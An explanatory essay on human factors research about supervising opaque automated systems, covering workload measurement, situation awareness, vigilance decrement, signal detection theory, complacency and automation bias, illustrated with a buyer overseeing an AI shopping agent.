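# The mental effort of supervising automated systems whose workings are hidden

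## What does supervising an opaque automated system ask of a person?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person watches it, adjusts its instructions and steps in when something goes wrong. The engineer Thomas Sheridan did much to establish the term, and the usual examples are the control room of a chemical plant and an airliner on autopilot. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied this kind of monitoring since the 1940s. An automated system is opaque when its supervisor cannot see its steps, data sources or reasons, or cannot follow them.

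Suppose a woman's washing machine breaks down, and she asks an AI agent to buy a new one that costs less than 450 euros, is no wider than 60 centimetres and can be delivered by Friday. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking many steps with software tools. This one opens shop pages, compares models, fills a basket and pays. The woman is now a supervisor, because she has handed over the work but will have to live with the result.

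That leaves her five things to do. She has to know the goal, including the parts she didn't think to mention, such as not buying from an unknown reseller. She has to keep track of how far the agent has got. She has to notice when it departs from what she wanted, for instance when a three-year protection plan turns up in the basket. Then she has to work out why, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the shop adds the plan by default, she can just remove it, but if the agent misread her instructions, it may also have chosen the wrong machine. Finally, she has to do all this before the agent pays.

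*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 seminar about supervising AI systems, similarly describes oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. According to the report, oversight works only if the supervisor has access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. Private end-users like the buyer have no such duty, though the mental task is much the same for her. Opacity mainly takes away her access to the facts.

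### Three kinds of opacity

Some systems do not display their steps. The buyer sees a spinning icon and, four minutes later, an order number. She has to infer from the result what happened in between, remember the last state she saw, and decide how often to stop what she is doing and check. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, describes how an automatic controller can "camouflage" a fault by correcting for it, so that the operators see no trend until the process is already beyond control. An agent that switches to another seller without telling her after the first shop's payment page fails would leave the buyer in a similar position, because the order would still look normal.

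Other systems display their steps but not their data flows, meaning what they read, from where, and what they send to whom. Even if the buyer can watch every click, she may not know that the high product rating came from the seller's own page, or that the agent gave her phone number to three shops while asking about delivery. She has the extra work of questioning where each piece of information came from, with no cue as to which pieces deserve it, and of keeping in mind what the agent can access and where that might end up. Checking the outcome helps little, because the machine can be the right width and price even though the agent has shared her phone number.

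A system can also display its steps in a form that the supervisor cannot understand. The agent might print a trace, a record of its steps and reasons, in which it scores 200 models on 40 attributes. The buyer then has to interpret the trace by finding the lines that matter, translating them into her own terms, and judging whether the whole is sensible when she cannot retrace it. Bainbridge thought such checking was impossible in principle to do in real time for many industrial systems, because the computer considers more dimensions, faster and by more exact criteria, than a person can. The operator can only judge at "some meta-level" whether a decision looks acceptable. She argued that if people are to check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

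One agent can be opaque in all three ways at once, and fixing one kind of opacity may worsen another. For example, showing every step on the screen reveals the steps but can produce a trace that nobody manages to read. Transparency (design that shows what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next) therefore does not automatically reduce the supervisor's mental effort.

### Workload and cognitive load

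Inferring, remembering and interpreting all draw on attention and memory, of which a person has a limited amount. Workload is the share of that limited capacity that a task takes up. This sounds simple enough, but Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, sorted through 68 published definitions and found none that the whole field accepts. A good many of them come down to a ratio that changes from moment to moment:

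workload = mental resources the task requires ÷ mental resources the person has available

The ratio depends on the person as well as the task. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* distinguishes task load, the amount of work a person has to do, from mental workload, the person's experience of doing it. It cites a widely accepted definition in which past experience and outside support both affect mental workload. Someone who has bought a dozen appliances online will probably find the same agent easier to supervise than a first-time buyer would. Longo and colleagues also note that most of the ratio definitions leave out overload, where the task requires more than the person has. Overload is the main concern for a supervisor, because the machine keeps running even if she falls behind.

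"Cognitive load" comes from a different tradition. The educational psychologist John Sweller developed cognitive load theory to help teachers design lessons around the limits of working memory. The theory divides a learner's load into intrinsic load, which comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load, which comes from how it is presented, and germane load, which is the effort of building lasting knowledge. Longo and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the three are independent or can be added up. Teachers want students to carry some germane load because they know more afterwards, whereas human factors engineers mostly want to know whether an operator can cope now, with capacity to spare if an alarm goes off.

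Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless for most purposes. In supervision, though, it obscures the possibility that some of the effort a designer spares the supervisor would have taught her how the system behaves.

### Situation awareness

A supervisor also needs an accurate understanding of the situation, which she can lack even when she works hard. This understanding is usually called situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who first formally defined the term in 1988, divided it into three levels. The first is perception of the relevant elements, as when a buyer sees that the agent is on a certain shop's checkout page with two items in the basket. The second is comprehension of what those elements mean for her goals. Here, she understands that the second item is a protection plan that takes the total over 450 euros. The third is projection of what will happen next,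 as when she anticipates that the agent will pay within seconds unless she stops it.

A supervisor can't perceive steps and data flows that the system doesn't display. If the system displays a trace she can't comprehend, she perceives a great deal but has little basis for predicting what the system will do next.

Researchers can't infer awareness from workload, or workload from awareness, because the two don't reliably rise and fall together. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, surveyed 550 studies and found that the correlation was positive in some, negative in others and absent in the rest. This makes sense for supervision, because a buyer who finds the job effortless may be keeping track of everything, or she may have stopped looking and fallen "out of the loop", the literature's term for a supervisor who has lost track and is slow to take over.

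Some critics think the concept of situation awareness is circular, because investigators infer from an operator's wrong response that he lost awareness, and then use that loss to explain the response. The objection is stronger against accident reports than against experiments that test awareness separately, before the operator responds.

### Measuring effort

The most common way to measure workload is to ask people about it. The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that people fill in during a task or just after it. Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* draws on 16 experiments, some with supervisory control tasks, in which people rated ten workload-related factors. The finished index has six scales. The ratings and weights below are invented examples for the buyer after a frustrating 15 minutes with her agent.

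| Scale | What the person rates | Rating (0–100) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 |
| Physical demand | How much bodily effort it took | 5 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed the pace was | 20 | 2 |
| Performance | How well it went (a high rating means badly) | 30 | 1 |
| Effort | How hard she had to work to get that result | 50 | 3 |
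| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged she felt | 60 | 4 |

The weights come from a separate step, in which the person goes through all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that has more to do with workload as she understands it. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15, which here gives 54. Many researchers skip the weighting and average the six ratings, which here would give 39. Hart found 29 studies that compared the two methods. The unweighted version was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart concluded that researchers can apparently use either.

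The main weakness of the index is that its ratings are judgements, which people make relative to what they have just been doing. Hart reports that scores shift when an easy or difficult task comes immediately before, that many people use only part of the scale, and that nobody has established a "redline" above which workload is too high. Much supervision is monotonous, and *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload from brain activity, points out that questions asked during a monotonous task can rouse the person and so change the state they were meant to record.

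Performance on the main task is an unreliable measure of mental effort, because people can hide a rising load by trying harder. Researchers often add a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. A slower response means the main task leaves less spare capacity. This can reveal strain while performance on the main task still looks perfect, and a reaction time, unlike a rating, has a true zero. But the second task can interfere with the first, and according to Longo and colleagues, it detects only large changes in workload. In Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, seeing and hearing also draw on partly separate pools of capacity, so a task with tones may miss much of the load on someone watching a screen.

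Bodily signals can also indicate workload, since heart rate generally rises and the pupils widen as workload increases. Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, count it as an advantage that such signals are continuous and don't interrupt the person. But their cause can be hard to identify, because physical exertion and worry also raise heart rate. *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* describes a simulation in which one person's heart rate was high during the normal phase, in anticipation of a problem. It fell back towards normal once the problem arrived, so heart rate alone would have wrongly suggested that workload had fallen.

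Pupils respond to light as well as to thought, and according to Longo and colleagues, they stop responding once a person is overloaded. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* includes an experiment with the video game Pong. As the game got harder, the players' pupils widened and then narrowed, while their scores kept falling. The same pupil size could therefore mean a moderate load or an excessive one.

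The evidence that these instruments all measure one underlying quantity is poor, so averaging them may not help. In *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* (2015), Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues recorded brain activity, blood flow and oxygen in the brain, heart activity, eye movements and ratings from 150 people as they watched for threats and changes in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. The individual measures were reliable, and several distinguished the harder scenarios from the easier ones, but their correlations did not point to a general workload factor.

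Ratings also don't reliably track performance. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) compared overall NASA-TLX scores with ten performance measures from demanding attention tasks. People who reported a higher workload did significantly worse on only four of them. Agreement may be better when researchers follow one person over time instead of comparing different people. The paper describes two ways forward. Researchers could use whichever measure predicts the outcome that matters, such as missed faults, and stop claiming that it captures "workload" as such. Or they could accept that ratings, bodily signals and performance reflect several different things, and find out what each one is. On either view, a claim that a design reduces the supervisor's workload means little unless the reader knows which measure went down.

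### Measuring awareness

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. While people work in a simulator, the experimenter freezes it at unpredictable moments, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. In a simulated purchase, the experimenter might ask which shop the agent is on, whether the basket is still within budget, and what the agent will do next.

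The method's strength is that its questions have right answers, so the scores do not depend on how aware people believe they are. Its main weakness is the freeze, which interrupts the activity under study and requires a simulation, ruling out most real work. The method also tests what people can recall with the screens dark, whereas a good supervisor may remember little but know exactly where to look. If the questions concern steps that an opaque system never displayed, a low score reflects the display at least as much as the person.

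### Bainbridge's ironies

None of these instruments measures how a supervisor's abilities change over years of supervising, which was Bainbridge's subject. She wrote that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to people. They are left with two jobs, monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and an up-to-date picture of its state, and automation erodes all three. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now control the process like an inexperienced one, overcorrecting and then struggling to tell whether the problem lies in the plant or in his own actions. Knowledge of the process develops through use and feedback, and people retrieve it less easily the less often they need it. The picture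 of the current state takes time to build. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator suddenly called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. A takeover also usually means that something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

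Monitoring is no easier, because people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, and they check less once a system has run well for a long time. The old remedy of making operators keep a log fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Worse, the operator must judge whether the automatic system is doing its job properly, although the company installed it because it does that job better than the operator. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." Adding a person as a check can also make performance worse. She cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

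Her paper, about five pages long, presents an argument rather than an experiment. It relies on other people's findings, a correlational study she calls preliminary, and one or two anecdotes, including one about a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless the management was present. "Impossible" is also too strong for a case like the washing machine, where the buyer can check the width and price in a few seconds. The argument is strongest where the supervisor would have to redo the system's reasoning to check it, or would have to finish the job herself.

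The point about practice may soon apply to the buyer. She can spot a bad deal today because she has spent years shopping for herself. Bainbridge reported a similar worry that the plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator, though she conceded that a simulator cannot reproduce unforeseen faults. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

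## Why is watching for rare failures tiring?

Bainbridge's point that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch goes back to a wartime problem. British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, where a radar observer watched a screen for the small blips that revealed German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (1993), a review chapter, reports that the observers were well trained and motivated, yet missed more and more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

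### Mackworth's clock

In the test that Mackworth published in 1948, a volunteer watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step per second, like the second hand of a clock. Occasionally the pointer jumped two steps, and the volunteer had to report it. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives it as about 12 per half-hour. At either rate, roughly 99 out of every 100 movements were single steps.

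Mackworth had some volunteers watch for one hour and some for two, while others did two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break in between. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then more slowly until the end of the two hours. People who took the break recovered fully. In another version, the volunteers also waited for a phone call, which came after an hour. The caller encouraged them to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. Mackworth also warned some volunteers to be on high alert whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this had no effect. The phone call may therefore have helped because it interrupted the watch, not because of what the caller said.

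Researchers call the fall in detections during a watch the vigilance decrement. Its size varies a good deal. A review of the field's first 75 years, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. One group's detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75%, while the other two groups' rates fell from around 70% to just above 50%.

The decline also comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found that for stationary signals the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Losses were larger for moving signals, which he attributed to tired eyes. In a later analysis, he found that at least half of the final loss came within the first 15 minutes. He also complained that few researchers had properly measured how well people could detect the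 signal before the watch began, and that many averaged their results over blocks of 10 to 30 minutes. Such averaging hides the steepest part of the curve, so the decline may well start sooner than the published curves suggest.

Performance starts to decline even sooner when signals are faint or brief. *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources* (Matthews, Warm and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment in which people watched for a particular digit, and blurring the digits produced a substantial decline within 5 to 10 minutes. When ordinary events come faster, people detect signals more slowly and less accurately, and their performance usually drops more steeply, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. Irregular timing also worsens performance, apparently because people can no longer rest between events.

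Memory load has a similar effect. An observer can notice relatively easily that one of two lines on a screen is longer than the other, because both are in view. Noticing that both lines are slightly longer than usual is harder, because the observer has to remember the usual length. A buyer who checks her agent's shopping basket against a spending limit she has to remember is doing something like the harder task. Showing the limit next to the total would make her task more like the easier one.

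### Missing a fault or hesitating to report it

A person can miss a fault because she noticed nothing, or because she noticed something but didn't think it was worth reporting. In the early 1960s, vigilance researchers adopted signal detection theory, which separates these two causes. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some evidence that something is wrong. Faulty events usually give more evidence than ordinary ones, but some ordinary events give more than some faulty ones. The observer reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. With a lower threshold, she catches more real faults (hits) but also reports more faults that aren't there (false alarms).

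Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average ordinary event and the average faulty one, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. The criterion is:

c = −½[z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

It is zero when she is as likely to miss a fault as to raise a false alarm, and positive when she leans towards saying nothing. Here is an invented example of one person's results at two points in a watch.

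| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 10% | 1.28 | −1.28 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Later | 70% | 2.5% | 0.52 | −1.96 | 2.48 | 0.72 |

Her sensitivity has barely changed, and nearly all of the drop in her hit rate comes from her greater reluctance to report faults. If d′ had fallen to 2.48 and her criterion had stayed at zero, she would still have caught 89% of the faults. If only her criterion had moved, she would have caught 71%. Judging her by hits alone would therefore exaggerate the decline in her ability to spot faults.

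That reluctance can be reasonable. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 events are faults. At the start of the watch, she would raise the alarm 108 times and be right 9 times. Later, she would raise it about 32 times and be right 7 times. She would miss two more faults but avoid 74 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a false alarm stops a production line but terrible if a missed fault kills somebody.

One explanation for the shift is that people learn how rare the signals are. Many experimenters begin with a short practice session in which signals are frequent, so volunteers start the real watch expecting too many of them. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that observers typically reported too many signals at first, and that their reports then fell towards the true number. A supervisor whose agent has just completed 50 correct purchases might similarly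 come to expect fewer mistakes.

Researchers have argued for sixty years about whether sensitivity falls too. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became more reluctant to report a signal while their sensitivity, measured as d′, held steady, whereas Jane Mackworth and a colleague found clear drops in d′. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman offered a way to reconcile these results. He had people listen for a faint tone buried in noise, or for a tone slightly louder than the usual one, at 15 or 30 sounds per minute. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which points to a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Sensitivity fell only when the sounds came at the faster rate and people had to remember the usual loudness.

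See and colleagues then pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity declined in most of them, including many that Parasuraman's account would have excluded. Their results also complicate the advice to slow things down, because a faster pace did not predict a greater loss of sensitivity when people compared symbols such as digits with something they had to remember. Checking an agent's written steps against one's own instructions is closer to that task than to listening for a louder tone.

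Much of this evidence is hard to interpret because observers in vigilance studies make very few false alarms. Teichner refused to use signal detection measures for that reason, and in 2016 Thomson and colleagues used the same point to argue against the idea of sensitivity loss in general. Suppose hits fall from 90% to 70% and the volunteer makes no false alarms in either period. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, the researcher enters a small one, say 0.5%, for both periods. The calculated d′ then drops from 3.86 to 3.10. But if the volunteer had only become more reluctant to report a signal, her true false alarm rate, already too low to observe, would have fallen as well, and her true d′ would not have changed.

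To get around this, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and included tempting wrong answers, such as animals without four legs. When they compared only the targets with these wrong answers, people had become more reluctant to respond but no less sensitive. Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that this critique had theoretical and methodological problems. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that the artefact is real but doesn't justify rejecting sensitivity loss in every kind of watch.

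People also sometimes stop looking. If the observer in the table had kept her original rates of 90% hits and 10% false alarms while looking, but looked away during one event in five, she would have scored 72% hits and 8% false alarms. That gives a d′ of 1.99 and a c of 0.41, so she would seem both less sensitive and more reluctant, although neither was true while she was looking. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani tried to separate these possibilities by varying the strength of the signals, and found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater reluctance and more lapses. When another team applied the method to a larger set of data from a different task, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

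The shift in criterion is therefore the best-supported part of the decline. Sensitivity probably also falls in some demanding tasks, though by less than the older estimates.

### Is watching restful?

Heart rate and skin conductance, two of the usual signs of arousal (how awake and alert a person is), do not reliably track vigilance. This counts against the view, which most researchers held for a long time, that watchkeeping is dull but undemanding and that people miss things because having little to do lowers their arousal. There was some evidence for that view, since Mackworth had found that amphetamine reduced the decline in performance.

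Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence and concluded that vigilance "requires hard mental work and is stressful," based partly on workload ratings. People who have just finished a vigilance task tend to rate its workload near the top of the NASA-TLX scale, generally higher than that of mental arithmetic or grammatical reasoning. Mental demand and frustration contribute most to these ratings, which also rise when the signals are fainter.

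Evidence also comes from blood flow in the brain. *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment in which people watched pairs of lines for 30 minutes while ultrasound measured the speed of blood in the arteries on each side of the brain. Blood flow slowed as detections fell. It stayed level in people who looked at the same lines with no task to do, so a dull screen alone did not slow it. Flow was also higher in people who had to remember the usual length of the lines, mainly on the right side of the brain, whereas a general change in blood pressure would probably have affected both sides.

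This is good evidence that the task itself makes demands on the brain, but weaker evidence that the brain runs short of anything, because blood flow might also slow if people stopped trying so hard.

People report distress after keeping watch, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that watching is restful. Studies since the 1970s have found higher levels of stress hormones after a three-hour watch that was supposed to be understimulating, and self-reported fatigue that more than doubled in 40 minutes. In the 2017 study by Matthews, Warm and Smith, 220 students did two watches of only 12 minutes each. Their task engagement, a combination of energy, motivation and concentration, fell by about one standard deviation, and their distress rose by about half a standard deviation.

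### Why detections fall

Warm and his colleagues attribute the decline to the watcher having to keep making the same kind of judgement without a pause. In their account, this uses up limited mental resources faster than she can restore them, so she does worse even though she is still trying.

Other researchers think the problem is that the task doesn't hold the watcher's attention. According to underload theories, monotony makes her disengage. In a version that Ian Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997, repetition makes her "mindless", and she responds by routine and withdraws effort from the task. In mind-wandering theories, her attention also shifts to other thoughts, such as her plans for the evening. Some researchers combine these ideas with the first explanation and suggest that she still has the resources but loses control over how she directs them.

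Grier, Warm and colleagues tested Robertson's proposal in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003). For 50 minutes, 64 students acted as quality inspectors. Every three seconds, a picture of an electronic part appeared for a fifth of a second, showing a large dot with a smaller dot on either side. One part in 20 was damaged, with one small dot 1.5 centimetres from the large dot instead of 1 centimetre. Half of the students pressed a key for each damaged part. The other half pressed it for every good part and held back for damaged ones, a procedure Robertson's group had designed to encourage mindlessness.

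Students given the second procedure found the work no easier or less stressful, which is evidence against the idea that it made them withdraw their effort. Both groups rated their workload high, at almost the same level, and were more distressed and less engaged than the norm. Both also had more intrusive thoughts about the task and their performance than before they started. Detections fell in both groups, but less in the supposedly mindless condition. That condition also produced many more false alarms, 15.8% against 3.0%, perhaps because repeatedly switching between pressing a key and holding back is hard.

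The experiment counts against the claim that watchers stop making an effort, but it doesn't show that they run out of mental resources. Only 16 students in each group rated their workload. They did so once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether effort changed as detections fell. The comparison task, sorting playing cards, was rated much lower in workload but lasted only four minutes. The high ratings are also consistent with mind-wandering, since a student who kept drifting off and having to refocus might well have found the hour demanding and frustrating.

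Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tried a more direct comparison. They interrupted 266 students partway through a demanding watch, of a kind in which performance declines in under five minutes. For a little under two minutes, some students rested while the screen counted down the time, some switched to watching for a letter, and the others carried on. Accuracy improved only in those who rested. Afterwards their responses were 18 milliseconds slower than before the interruption, compared with 33 for those who had switched tasks and 70 for those who had carried on. These results fit depletion and are hard to explain with a simple monotony theory, since waiting for a countdown to end is hardly stimulating. The accuracy result calls for some caution, though, because the measure of sensitivity Helton and Russell used can drop when people only become more reluctant to respond. Greater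 reluctance should also slow responses, so the response times can't rule out this explanation.

Nobody has settled what the resource is. If the only sign of depletion is that people miss more signals, then depletion can't explain why they miss them. Researchers have tried to measure the resource independently through blood flow and task engagement, but engagement includes motivation, so a link between engagement and detections fits either theory. The question matters in practice because a depleted supervisor needs less to do, while an underloaded one might benefit from more. The 2025 review suggests that several of these processes operate at once, to different degrees in different tasks, which seems right given how mixed the evidence is.

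### Laboratory watches and real supervision

In the usual laboratory vigilance task, the observer has had a few minutes of practice, knows exactly what a signal looks like, and has nothing else to do. Signals typically make up 2% to 5% of events, but closer to 20% in some short modern tasks.

Real failures can be much rarer than the signals in laboratory studies. Researchers can't easily study such low rates, because they need several signals in each period of the watch to calculate a percentage of detections, and a fault that occurs once a month is too rare for that. They do know that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, and that people who have got used to a low rate continue to do worse even after the rate rises. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate how many failures a real supervisor would catch. They may also overstate how much her performance declines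 during a single watch, since someone who expects almost no failures is already reluctant to report one at the start, and that reluctance has less room to grow.

Results for more complex tasks are mixed. In a series of experiments in the 1960s, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but their detection rate declined little or not at all. In another study from the same period, monitoring three displays instead of one made the decline begin almost immediately. Later work suggests that some extra mental demand helps, but that the benefit soon runs out. A supervisor with a varied job may therefore not show the decline Mackworth found, but steady performance can also mean that she was missing signals from the start.

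Expertise helps under some conditions. In 1981, Fisk and Schneider trained people over several hundred trials to detect certain signals almost automatically, and their performance did not decline. Such training may help an inspector who looks for the same crack in the same part every day, but it is probably less useful to someone supervising an AI agent, whose next mistake may look nothing like the last. Experience also does not always prevent the decline. The wartime radar observers were not novices, and in a more recent simulation of sentry duty, soldiers became slower to spot targets over three hours. The researchers recommended limiting such duty to an hour or less.

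Perhaps the most important difference is how long the evidence stays visible. Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, and Grier's damaged parts disappeared after a fifth of a second. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay in view until someone notices them. An unwanted protection plan is such a signal if it sits in the basket until the buyer checks out. A line in a fast-scrolling trace, or a message that the agent sends to a shop and never displays again, is more like the double jump. So a system's design partly determines whether its supervisor faces a vigilance problem.

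Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, real supervisors can also decide how often to look. The buyer is unlikely to stare at her agent for half an hour. She will answer her email and glance back now and then, and how often will depend on how much she trusts the agent.

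## Why do people check less when automation usually works?

Automation would save people little effort if they had to watch it all the time, so part of the purpose of a good system is to let them check it less. Researchers call it complacency when a supervisor checks less often than the system's real risk of failure warrants. The term came from aviation, where investigators applied it to pilots and air traffic controllers who had assumed that all was well shortly before an accident. Such reports can be criticized as circular for the same reason as reports of lost situation awareness.

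### Complacency in a flight simulation

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they considered the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the person was supposed to catch. For some people, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant at either a low or a high level. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

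After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

It seems more likely that people with constant automation gave their attention to the steering and the fuel, which obviously needed it, and left the malfunctions to the routine than that they suffered from the vigilance decrement. The 20 minutes might suggest the decrement, but it doesn't fit well because it is typical of people who only watch, and here those people did best. The people with varying automation had also worked just as long.

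A long record of success can't be the whole explanation either, because the constant condition included people whose automation was unreliable throughout and who had good reason to keep checking. Perhaps people form an opinion of a system early on and don't revise it until its behaviour visibly changes.

The simulation also had to produce enough failures to measure within two hours. A buyer whose AI agent makes its first serious mistake after six months of good purchases is probably in a worse position than the simulation's participants.

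### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice or output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads supervisors to overlook problems the system didn't point out (errors of omission) and to do something wrong because the system recommended it (errors of commission). For example, if the buyer's agent labels a seller "trusted" and the buyer approves the payment without looking at the seller's reviews, she may be making an error of commission.

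People may not know that they will behave this way. In one experiment, a false automated alert told pilots to shut down an engine, and all of them did. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would never shut down an engine because of such an alert, and would only have reduced its power to idle.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap, with attention central to both. A complacent supervisor attends to something other than the system, while a biased one may attend to the system's advice but pay too little attention to evidence that would contradict it. A buyer could easily do both, first by ignoring the agent while it shops and then by accepting its summary of what it did.

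The same review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In a 1998 study, pilots with about 440 hours of flying caught more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed signs of complacency. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers had a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes in advance. When the device failed near the end, far fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they had handled the traffic without the device. Practice may not help because most practice with a reliable system consists of checking it and finding nothing wrong.

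Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In one study of pilots, having a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference. The conclusion about training may be a little too strong. Some training has reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, while an aviation programme did reduce omissions among student pilots. Training can apparently reduce particular errors without removing the bias that causes them.

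### Where people look

If complacency is mainly a matter of attention, it helps to know what makes people look at one thing and not another. John Senders studied this in the 1960s with a row of dials. His starting point was a theorem from signal processing, according to which anyone who wants to reconstruct a wave from separate samples has to take at least two samples per cycle. A dial's bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency at which its pointer fluctuates, so an ideal observer would need:

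looks per second = 2 × W

A pointer that fluctuates at up to 0.03 cycles per second needs a look about every 17 seconds, while one that fluctuates at up to 0.48 cycles per second needs almost one look per second. The rule depends only on how fast the reading can change, not on what the dial measures.

Senders had five students watch four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The number of looks rose almost linearly with bandwidth, with a slope of 2.44, close to the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, the relationship was again nearly linear, but the slope was only 0.61. By the predicted rate, people looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest only half as often as they needed to. Senders thought people might be forgetting what the slow dials had last shown and checking again. People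 may also be able to read a pointer's speed as well as its position, in which case one look per cycle is enough.

Because Senders had only five participants in each of these studies, Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated the six-dial version with 86 students and a modern eye tracker in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. They found nearly the same line. They also recorded each dial's reading at every moment, which 1960s technology had not allowed. Students were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and they were also more likely to look when the pointer was moving fast, so they were not checking each dial on a fixed schedule.

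The students noticed only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. Someone who glances at a slow pointer every few seconds can easily follow it but still miss the moment it crosses the line.

The position of the dials also affected how often students looked at them. When the fastest dial was in the middle of the display and the slowest in a corner, students looked at the fastest 0.55 times a second and the slowest 0.13 times. When the two swapped places, and some of the other dials moved as well, the rates were 0.43 and 0.25, and students caught 48% of crossings instead of 53%. A few degrees of eye movement had changed what they monitored, yet they rated the effort of moving their eyes almost the same in both arrangements (6.9 and 7.2 out of 10).

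Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined influences of this kind in a model called SEEV, short for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Salience, expectancy and value make a person more likely to look somewhere, and effort makes them less likely to. Expectancy corresponds to Senders's bandwidth, and value is how much it matters to notice what happens there. Expectancy and value are hard to tell apart in practice. In a classic study of 40 pilots, researchers interpreted frequent looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance, but Neville Moray pointed out that the pilots may have looked most at whatever moved fastest.

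A hidden process affects all four factors, as the buyer's case shows.

| Factor | Meaning | What changes when the process is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How much something stands out | The agent switches sellers, but nothing on the screen moves or changes colour |
| Effort | How much work a look takes | She has to open a log, find the relevant lines and interpret them |
| Expectancy | How often she expects something to happen there | She never sees anything happen, so she comes to expect nothing |
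| Value | How much it matters to notice | She doesn't know that the agent is sending out her phone number, so she doesn't know what is at stake |

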